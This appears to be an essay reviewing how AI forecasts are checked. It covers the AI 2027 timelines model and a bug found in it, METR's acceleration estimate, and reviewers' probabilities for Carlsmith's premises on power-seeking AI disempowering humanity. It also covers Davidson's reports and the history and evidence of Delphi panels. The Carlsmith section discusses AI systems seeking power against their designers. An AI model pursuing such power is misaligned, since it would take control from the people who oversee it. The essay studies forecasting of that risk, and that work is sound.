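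The November change rests on METR's investigation of the AI company Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. It guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

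If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this acceleration is five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the conclusion.

METR's figure also allows a rough test of the bug that titotal found. The model took the overall speed of AI progress to be the average of the software research speed v and 1, since AI did not speed up the supply of computing power. AI 2027 puts the typical distance to a superhuman coder at about 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Following the two rules from April 2025 with these values gives an overall speed-up in October 2026 of about 1.7 with the published code, which is the figure METR's estimate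 implies, and about 1.2 with the corrected code.

This was luck, because the published code was wrong by its authors' own account and gave absurd results for 2022. METR examined only one company, and its widest range, from 1.1 to 2.9, implies an AI contribution of about 1.1 to 2.5, which also includes the corrected model's figure. But if the estimate of 1.7 is about right, the bug was compensating for something else in the model that was too slow, and fixing the bug moved the forecast further from what happened.

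The people who wrote *AI 2027* now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, but their change of mind is weaker evidence than an independent forecast would be. On their current view, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is well above 42.5%, and the corrected forecast will probably score worse than the uncorrected one. If progress slows instead, titotal's corrections will have improved the forecast's score. Whether the corrections were right about the code does not depend on either outcome.

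### Whether a journal would have done better

The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the critique on his blog under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles", called it excellent, and argued that the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thinks the way to get criticism as thorough as titotal's is to "post the wrong answer (at length) on the internet" and then improve the model in response. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that *AI 2027* had gone through the most intense round of feedback of any big writing project he had seen.

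Other readers defended Cowen's suggestion. A journal editor chooses reviewers independently of the authors, lets them stay anonymous, and decides whether the authors have answered them. In open comment review, the authors choose the reviewers and decide for themselves whether they have answered them. One defender added that titotal's critique would probably never reach as many people as the original. *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors in its first weeks, well before the critique appeared, and most would see pages of supplements and assume that somebody had checked them. Outsiders could still have criticized *AI 2027* after journal review.

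Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a more rigorous model would have taken much longer and would probably have led to similar conclusions about whether 2027 was plausible. Saving time is a strong reason for not refining the model's inputs, which new data had overtaken within a year, but a weaker reason for not checking its structure and code more carefully. The bug in the speed-up rule was as easy to find in March 2025 as in June.

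A journal might not have found the errors. In the experiments at medical journals, reviewers missed most of the planted mistakes, even though these were mostly visible in the text. The speed-up bug was in a program that a journal's reviewers might never have run. The main advantage of a journal would have been to give somebody the job of examining the timelines model. The authors could have done that without a journal, by asking one of their hundred readers to run the model backwards.

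Another weakness of relying on outsiders after publication is that they choose what to read. titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, and examined the code only because the report kept spreading. The resulting critique was almost as long as the supplement it examined. A less famous report with the same bug might never have attracted such a reader. A climate researcher suggested a middle way: publishing expert commentaries alongside a report so that readers can see where the experts disagree. Kokotajlo liked the idea and said the group might try some version of it.

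Readers also found an error after publication in the first report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a project that repeatedly surveys AI experts and other forecasters. The error was in the survey wording, and the organisers corrected it. Catching errors early matters even more for a survey than for a model. Anyone can rerun a corrected program in minutes, but the organisers have to survey people again if a question was badly worded. A reader who checks the questionnaire before it goes out can prevent that.

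## Reviewers who publish their own numbers

The comments on *AI 2027* are private, so outsiders can't tell how many of its hundred reviewers believed its date. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, handled a staff member's report more openly in 2021. It asked reviewers for a probability at each step of the argument, and the author posted their answers online with his replies.

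### Twelve reviews of one argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated as a draft in April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems beyond human control will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He splits the claim into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or political strategy, and that makes plans and understands what power would do for them.
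2. Incentives (80%): people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment (40%): the failures grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
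6. Catastrophe (95%): this loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith calls them "subjective, unstable".

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers to read the report, summarise its argument, list their objections and give their own probability for each premise. Twelve reviewers agreed to publish their answers. Their probabilities, in per cent, are below.

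| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
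| *Carlsmith* | *65* | *80* | *40* | *65* | *40* | *95* | *5* |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | under 1 | under 0.1 | under 0.001 |
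| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, merged the last five premises into two and gave each 95%.

The highest and lowest overall figures differ by a factor of nearly four million. Even without the two lowest, the factor is about 190, though everyone had read the same case. Pooling the answers doesn't give a clear estimate either, since their median is just under 3% and their mean is about 17%.

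The premises' probabilities are multiplied together, so the ratio between two people's answers matters more than the gap in percentage points. The widest split by ratio is over catastrophe, but only because the anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread the premise, answered under 0.1%. The other reviewers differed most over alignment difficulty (0.1% to 80%) and disempowerment (0.5% to 95%). Thorstad, a philosopher, gave the lowest answer to both. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent. Among the nine others who answered in Carlsmith's terms, the ratios were largest for timelines (10% to 90%) and high-impact failures (10% to 95%).

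Garfinkel's answers show how moderate disagreements compound. He starts at 30%, and multiplying by his probability for each later premise lowers this to 24%, 3.6%, 1.8%, 0.54% and finally 0.4%. Carlsmith's total is about 13 times as high. They differ most on alignment difficulty, where Carlsmith's figure is 2.7 times Garfinkel's, and then on timelines, where it is 2.2 times. On each of the other premises, they differ by a third or less.

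He explained the 15% in his written comments. He was least convinced by the claim that an AI system with slightly wrong objectives would usually want power. His counterexample was a couch potato, who makes plans and understands the world but has no urge to take it over. Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes would seize some kinds of power if it took little enough effort, and would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He said he was worried about a couch potato far better than any human at science and strategy. But he granted that brilliant scientists can be quite like couch potatoes, so making an AI system better at science might not make it much more inclined to seek power.

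The separate premises also show when two people agree only by coincidence. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave 2%. The engineer thought the systems were very likely to come but expected early accidents to teach people how to prevent big failures. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build them by 2070 but thought large failures were nearly certain if people deployed misaligned ones. If a reader becomes sure that such systems are coming and sets timelines to 100%, the engineer's figure rises only to 2.5%, while Wallace's rises to 17%.

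Without their numbers, Garfinkel's and Soares's reviews of Carlsmith's report would have looked like agreement. Garfinkel found the report much clearer than almost anything else written on the subject, and very reasonable and balanced. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls it "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" and agrees that the risk is at least 5%. But Garfinkel's estimate of the risk is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's, and Soares's is about fifteen times Carlsmith's.

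### Multiplying and guessing directly

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He and Soares both worried that splitting a claim into many steps lowers the total. Someone who cautiously gives each of six steps 80% ends up at 26%, which may be lower than they intended. The later steps are particularly hard to judge because they require imagining a world where people have already failed several times, and in such a world they may keep failing.

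In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put Carlsmith's report to 21 superforecasters, people selected for their record of very accurate short-range forecasts. His *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their final medians from May 2023. They were more worried than he was about the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much less worried about the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall figure was 1%, while their premise medians multiply to 0.2%. Part of that gap arises because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

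The exercise also exposed a problem with the wording. Reviewers can misread a definition, and this can go unnoticed if they only comment. The same forecasters put the chance of Carlsmith's advanced systems by 2070 at 80%, but the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then at only 40%. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, for two readings of "strategic awareness".

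According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his own estimate from 5% to more than 10% a year later. The reviews don't easily explain the increase, since seven of the twelve reviewers were below 5%. He later lowered his estimate, but only somewhat, in response to the superforecasters' 1%. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far a record on short-range questions carries over to forecasts about 2070, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. But he accepted that their low numbers had to reduce his estimate at least a little if high ones would have raised it.

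### Economists and philosophers on Tom Davidson's reports

Tom Davidson, Carlsmith's colleague, published two reports in 2021 with signed reviews. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, about ten times its current pace. In a summary for Coefficient Giving, he put the probability at 10% or more, based on at least a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time and at least a one-in-three chance that such growth follows. He thanked the economists Benjamin Jones, Chad Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Anton Korinek, among others, for comments or detailed reviews.

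Benjamin Jones made three main objections. Davidson had reasoned that growth might rise tenfold again because it had done so before, from 0.3% to 3%. Jones said the ratio depends on a very uncertain early figure. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He also expected pilots, doctors and the owners of old equipment to block their own replacement. His main point was that the slowest parts of an economy limit how fast it grows. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

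Jones and Davidson came closest to a testable disagreement over how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones thought it would rise by 50%. Davidson calculated that it would quadruple, using what he took to be the standard assumption about how easily people substitute one product for another. In his equation, output multiplies by 2^(−1/ρ), where ρ measures ease of substitution. His value of −½ gives 2² = 4, while Jones's answer requires a ρ of about −1.7. An economist who knows the evidence on ρ can therefore judge whose estimate is closer to the truth without forecasting AI.

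Davidson conceded that he now relied less on the tenfold argument because the early figure was uncertain. He still gave it some weight, because an economist in 1600 could have used the same objection to rule out 3% growth. The published report keeps the extrapolation, labelled naive, and discusses bottlenecks and the lack of any precedent for 30% growth. Davidson also said that in future he wanted to separate growth in human consumption from growth that includes consumption by AI systems and robots, a distinction Korinek's review had brought out. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it.

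Jones chose not to give a probability, but he thought 30% growth "very unlikely" and Davidson's estimate substantially too high. A reader can't tell whether he meant 5% (half of Davidson's lower bound) or something a thousand times smaller, and the two would call for very different responses.

The other report, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed attempt to build AGI. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year is

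1 / (N + n)

where n is the number of failed years and 1/N is the chance one would have given the very first year. With N = 300 and 64 failures by 2020, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 4%. If N is 100 it is 9%, and if N is 1,000 it is 1.5%. Counting researchers and computing power as well as years brought Davidson's central estimate to 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

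The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern reviewed the full report. Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) begins by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to dig for them. The version published three months later opens with a summary that names the four main inputs and tabulates the results, though it is unclear whether Hanson prompted this. The answer depends more on N than on anything else, so the most useful thing a reviewer could add is their own value of N. Davidson links to an online tool where anyone can try one.

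### FutureSearch's later date

FutureSearch went into more detail than most of these reviewers. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) put FutureSearch's estimates next to their own, both for the final date and for each obstacle AI must overcome to get from doing well on a set of AI research tasks to being a superhuman coder. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

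| Obstacle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take humans a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

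Schwarz, writing for FutureSearch in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, called the other authors' forecasts excellently done, but FutureSearch's own median for the superhuman coder, after allowing for factors outside the model, was 2033, against Lifland's 2030 and Jurkovic's 2028. FutureSearch expected AI to manage month-long tasks sooner than the other two did. Its later date came mainly from concerns about working without feedback, unforeseen obstacles and large codebases. One way to test which side is right is to watch for AI systems that turn a vague request into working software with no tests to guide them.

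The estimates were less independent than they look. FutureSearch used the same range as Lifland for when AI would master the research tasks at the start of the sequence. It also put its numbers into the authors' model, which contained the speed-up bug, and new estimates of a model's inputs can't reveal a mistake in the formula that combines them.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved their forecast dates towards FutureSearch's during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards their earlier dates early in 2026. These changes don't show who will be right. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still gives separate numbers for each author, who each chose their own weights for three ways of dating the automated coder.

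### Who is asked, and what they have already seen

Open Philanthropy employed both authors, chose the reviewers and later funded the superforecasters. It evidently did not choose only people who agreed with it, but any average still depends on whom it chose. If it had replaced the two least worried of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers with two people who shared Soares's view, the median would have risen from just under 3% to about 10%. An academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to publish the review, so the table omits at least one opinion. Several people were also involved in more than one forecast. Garfinkel reviewed Carlsmith's report and both of Davidson's, Carlsmith commented on both of Davidson's, and Kokotajlo and Lifland went on to write *AI 2027*.

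The reviewers also read Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. People asked for an estimate tend to stay near a figure they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose three reviewers would have said 10%, 20% and 60% unprompted, and each moves a third of the way towards an author's estimate of 60%. They would then say about 27%, 33% and 60%. The mean rises from 30% to 40%, and the estimates are closer together than they would have been unprompted.

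It is hard to tell how much Carlsmith's estimates anchored his reviewers. Four of the eleven who answered the incentives question gave exactly his 80%, but 80% is a popular round number, and three others gave 50%. Some had absorbed his views earlier, as Garfinkel had through previous drafts and conversations. The reviewers' totals varied enormously, which suggests that anchoring did not bring them close together, though it may have narrowed the range. Estimates of small probabilities can change greatly with the wording of a question. In a survey of the public run alongside a tournament on existential risks, the median estimate was 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another.

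Hiding the author's figures until reviewers have given theirs would remove one anchor, but the list of premises also anchors them. Lifland objected that the report asked how catastrophe might happen rather than what it would take to reach safety, and that this led everyone, including Carlsmith, to underestimate the risk. Reviewers who assign probabilities to the author's six premises can disagree about every number and still share that mistake.

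Published reviews help only people who read them. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* examined forecasts that Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had based partly on the organisation's reports. It judged the forecasts reasonable without analysing the reviews of those reports.

Most of these numbers also can't be scored for decades. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, Carlsmith's 5% will earn a Brier score of 0.0025 and Garfinkel's 0.4% a score of almost zero, a difference too small to show who had the better judgment. The timelines premise could resolve much sooner. If the systems Carlsmith describes exist within a few years, Wallace's 10% will score 0.81, Garfinkel's 30% will score 0.49, Carlsmith's 65% will score 0.12 and the anonymous engineer's 90% will score 0.01. Davidson's question about AGI has a deadline of 2036, and FutureSearch's date of 2033 may be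 the first to be proved wrong.

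## Delphi: revising estimates over several rounds

Carlsmith's reviewers gave their probabilities once, after seeing his. In a Delphi study, panellists estimate in private before they see anyone else's answers. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the repeated rounds in 1953 at RAND, which was then studying how to get better predictions from groups of experts. Their 1963 paper, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

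The method is a response to what goes wrong in meetings. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three problems. The person who talks most sways the group, although talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the conversation serves the interests of the people in the room and has little bearing on the question. And people give way to a majority even when they can see that it is wrong. Delphi replaces the meeting with questionnaires:

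1. An organiser sends every panellist the same questions, and each answers alone.
2. The organiser works out the median and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers) and sends them to the panel without names.
3. Panellists outside the middle half defend their answers or change them, as Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) explains in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*. The organiser passes on their reasons, again without names.
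4. Everyone answers again. Three rounds is the usual limit, because by then new ideas have dried up and people are bored, according to McKiernan's *Delphi Method*.
5. The median of the last round becomes the panel's answer, and nobody has to agree with it.

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) made the Delphi method famous. In the first questionnaire, one panel of scientists listed 49 breakthroughs that they thought urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, including chemical control over heredity. In the second, they spread probabilities over future periods for each breakthrough, and the experimenters worked out the year by which each panellist gave it an even chance. For chemical control over heredity, the median year was 1993, and the middle half of the panel ranged from 1982 to 2033.

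For the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer narrowed the wording to the correction of hereditary defects and asked for reasons from anyone whose date was unusually early or late. The median moved to 2000 and the range shrank to 1989–2015. The fourth questionnaire presented the majority's view alongside a minority's objection that doctors would have to treat the embryo while it was out of reach in the womb. The median stayed at 2000 and the range shrank again, to 1990–2010. In 2000, French doctors reported that they had corrected an inherited immune deficiency in infants by altering cells from their bone marrow, so the panel's date was about right and the minority was wrong that doctors would have to treat the embryo.

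### How a panel can agree without improving

Suppose five panellists estimate how many months it will take AI systems to reach some milestone, and the true answer is 85. The organiser tells them that their median estimate is 120, and each panellist moves their estimate halfway towards it.

| Panellist | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 100 |
| C | 120 | 120 |
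| D | 200 | 160 |
| E | 300 | 210 |
| **Median** | **120** | **120** |
| **Mean** | **152** | **136** |
| **Average miss** | **79** | **51** |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has halved, and the typical panellist is much closer to the truth. The median is still 35 months too late. B's estimate was off by five months and is now off by 15.

The median stays the same however far each person moves towards it. If B doesn't move and E goes all the way to 120, two people are still below 120 and nobody has crossed it. Dalkey noted that the median can change only when someone crosses it, so a panel whose members just move towards the median will never correct it.

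A good reason can change people's estimates. Suppose B convinces the others by explaining that a company has already finished half of the necessary work, and the estimates become 75, 80, 95, 100 and 180. The median is then 95, off by only ten months. But a bad reason can be just as persuasive. If E predicts a long chip shortage and convinces only C, who moves up to 160, the median also rises to 160.

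The mean behaves differently, and it can improve even if nobody gives any reasons. Let M be the panel's mean, H the mean of the people who keep their first estimate, and h their share of the panel. If everyone else moves a fraction w of the way towards M, then

new mean = M + w × h × (H − M)

The panel's mean moves towards the people who hold out. In the example, the panel's mean M is 152. If B and C hold out, their mean H is 100, and when the other three move halfway to M, the panel's mean falls to 141.6, which is closer to 85. If D and E hold out, H is 250 and the panel's mean rises to 171.6. Feeding back the mean therefore helps if the people who hold out are better informed, and does harm if they are merely stubborn.

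### Tests with students

Dalkey began testing this in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. He paid them to answer questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could estimate them, and Dalkey could check their estimates. Each group saw the median and quartiles of its answers, then answered again. The new median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80. Dalkey described the improvement as real but not particularly impressive.

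Answering a second time did not produce the improvement by itself. When groups did so without seeing a summary, 13 medians improved and 16 got worse. Students who kept their first answers had, on the whole, been more accurate than those who changed them, as the formula requires, but this accounted for only part of the improvement. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth also tended to move more, and Dalkey could not explain how a second look brought out this extra knowledge.

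In one experiment, students whose answers lay outside the middle half of the group's answers had to explain them, and the organisers circulated the explanations. This group improved no more than a group that saw only the numbers. But the students had no new facts to offer each other, and Dalkey thought that hard information might have more effect than further opinions. That matters for a trajectory report, because its reviewers may well know things about chips or training methods that the authors do not.

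Dalkey also found that agreement reached by revising is a weaker sign of accuracy than agreement at the start. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of answers. By the second round, the spread had shrunk more than the error, so the same spread went with a larger error than before. Even the spread of first answers understated uncertainty. When students gave a low, middle and high estimate, the combined distribution was three times as wide as the spread of their single best guesses.

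Delphi did better than discussion when the two were compared, but the samples were small. Two groups of five graduate students took turns using each method, and Delphi gave the better answer on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance. Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell that used real forecasts of 16 economic indicators. Delphi was more accurate on 13 and less accurate on two. Campbell then had the Delphi groups meet and agree on answers, and seven of their nine answers got worse.

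Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments of the next three decades in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi was more accurate than simply averaging separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than groups that talked freely in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. If the methods were equally good and each study were a coin toss, a result at least as good for Delphi as 12 to two would occur about once in 150 tries, and one at least as good as five to one about once in nine. So there is fairly strong evidence that Delphi beats averaging, and weaker evidence that it beats free discussion. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and studies in which a method fails may never be published. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

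The editorial *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their review, adds that validation studies are few and often leave out important conditions. A "Delphi" may have two rounds or five, and panellists may see reasons or only a median.

Some reviewers have been much harsher. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), written at RAND itself, Sackman judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted rigorous questionnaires to replace it. In 1991 Fred Woudenberg concluded from the published studies that Delphi is very good at producing consensus but no more accurate than other ways of using judgment. He attributed this consensus to pressure to conform, which anonymity was supposed to prevent. In 2011 Fergus Bolger and colleagues found that the majority's opinion had the strongest influence on panellists' revisions.

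Experiments on social influence help explain why the results conflict. Also in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts about Switzerland five times over. The estimates of those who saw other people's answers between rounds moved closer together, and these students grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger experiment online. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average improved, because people with accurate estimates revised them less. When one person was connected to all the others, the average drifted towards that person's estimate, right or wrong.

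A Delphi summary gives each panellist the same weight, so it is closer to Becker's networks in which everyone has equal influence. Open comment review looks more like the network with one person in the middle, since every reader sees the authors' estimate and few see one another's.

Some newer procedures bring back conversation. Panellists research the question, estimate alone, discuss their differences, then estimate alone again, and the organiser averages the second set of estimates. They talk to share evidence and clarify the question, and do not have to agree. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites several studies in which structured discussion made human forecasts more accurate. In two of them, discussion improved calibration even when all the experts had the same background material, so the benefit does not come only from pooling facts.

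### What RAND's experts expected in 1964

Almanac questions probably make Delphi look more reliable than it would be for long-range forecasts. These questions already have answers, and students who remember a relevant fact have good reason to stand firm. On a question about 2045, a panellist who stands firm may know more or may just be more confident. Nobody finds out for decades, so panellists can't learn whose confidence to trust.

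Expert panels also take months, and the world changes in the meantime. Gordon and Helmer sent their questionnaires about two months apart. Between June 1963 and January 1964, their panel on war became more optimistic, and none of the people who answered both times raised their estimate of the chance of a major war within ten years. The experimenters thought events in between had probably changed the panelists' minds. As with the Centre for Future Generations' drafts, nobody can separate the effect of the news from that of the feedback.

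Their study had 82 respondents, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, in six panels on subjects from automation to space. On repeated questions, the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to five eighths of its original width. This narrowing overstates how much agreement the method produces, because the experimenters chose which questions to repeat. Of the 49 scientific breakthroughs, they accepted ten as settled after the second questionnaire, pursued 17 and dropped the other 22.

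The dates for many of the forecasts have now passed. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short RAND article, lists oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automatic translators among the successes. But the panels expected translating machines to be improving worldwide communication by 1984, and ordinary people began to use them only around the turn of the century. The panels also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000.

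The population forecast is the easiest to score because the outcome is a number and there is an obvious baseline. The panel's figures imply about 3.1 billion people in 1963, when the population was growing by roughly 2% a year.

| Year | Panel's median | Growth continues at 2% | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 billion | 4.7 billion | about 4.8 billion |
| 2000 | 5.1 billion | 6.4 billion | about 6.1 billion |

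Extending the population trend would have given far more accurate forecasts for both years. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's forecast was well below such an extrapolation and asked why. The panellists said they expected birth control to slow growth, though they found its acceptance hard to predict. Gordon and Helmer wondered in their report whether the forecast would have stayed the same if the panel had examined those reasons for another round or two. Their description of the world in 2100 included a population of 8 billion, a figure the world passed in 2022.

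The automation panel estimated when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, which people would now call a forecast about AI. In the third questionnaire the median was 1995, and the middle half of the panel ranged from 1985 to 2025. For the fourth, the experimenters explained that "comprehend" meant being able to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range to 1984 to 2000. No machine came close before the 2020s, so the panel had become less accurate as it came closer to agreement, and its narrower range excluded the late dates that were the most accurate.

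Delphi has done better over short periods on questions close to the panel's own work. McKiernan cites a study of the manufacturer American Hoist and Derrick, where Delphi forecasts of a new product's sales over its first two years were off by 4–5%, compared with 10–15% for statistical methods and about 20% for the company's usual informal forecasts. That is one product at one company, but such panelists have up-to-date knowledge of what they are forecasting and soon learn how accurate they were.

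### Japan's count of what came true

Japan has the longest record of Delphi forecasts of any country. Since 1971 its government has surveyed experts roughly every five years, usually in two rounds, about technologies that might arrive within 30 years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to have been fully or partly realised. Those surveys ran from 1971, with 644 topics, to 1992, with 1,149.

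*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, gives the results about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The well-known 70% figure therefore consists mostly of topics that only partly came true. The share that had fully come true fell from 28% to 10%. Some topics were not yet due after 20 years, but this was true of every survey. The later surveys covered more basic science, which may be harder to finish on time, and their assessors may also have been stricter.

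The figure for 1971 may also overstate the experts' accuracy. According to an English summary from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the assessors counted 530 of the 644 topics. They included topics that the experts had expected to come true before 1991, but seem to have included those expected later only if they had already come true.

These counts are only a loose measure of accuracy. Yokoo explains that the assessors did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A topic that the panel expected in 1985 but that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success. The counts also lack a baseline. Someone who listed what laboratories were already working on in 1971 might also have seen 70% of it come true at least in part.

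Individual topics show more clearly how the panels went wrong. In the 1992 survey, experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and wide industrial use of room-temperature superconductors by 2008. Each time they were asked when it would be possible to prevent cancer from spreading within the body, they gave a later date. They were too pessimistic about cloning. In the survey published in 1997, they expected scientists to be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015, but Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997, just after they had filled in the questionnaire.

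Yokoo thinks that a method which reports the median will inevitably leave out the views of the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, give the example of high-temperature superconductors, which were discovered in 1986. A few months earlier, some respondents had written that such materials might arrive early, but the published consensus did not reflect their view.

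Yokoo and Koshiba also measured the effect of the second round. In 2014, 4,309 specialists answered a first questionnaire on 932 topics, and 1,933 of them answered again after seeing the results. Those who answered both rounds kept 85% of their dates for when a technology would first work. They moved about 11% towards the most common answer and 5% away from it. The median date changed by more than a year on two or three topics in ten, usually moving two or three years later, and the spread of dates shrank on four or five in ten.

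Most of these topics were not yet due, so we can't judge from the comparison whether the later dates were better. The people who left after the first round had given different answers from the people who stayed, and this difference was larger overall than the difference between the two rounds. If over half of a panel drops out, the median can therefore move without anyone changing their mind. NISTEP's earlier surveys had kept more than 80% of their respondents. For the 2014 survey, NISTEP based its main analysis on the first round, partly to keep the unusual opinions that a second round tends to remove.

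### Panels on AI, and panels made of AI systems

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a 2025 Delphi study in which Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help attackers write working malware. Starting from a 25% chance of success without a model, the experts estimated the chance with increasingly capable models over two rounds. Two separate panels answered the same questions, and both thought that better models would help attackers more. But the second panel's estimates were lower, and the two differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A report that consulted only one panel would have made the estimates look more precise than they were.

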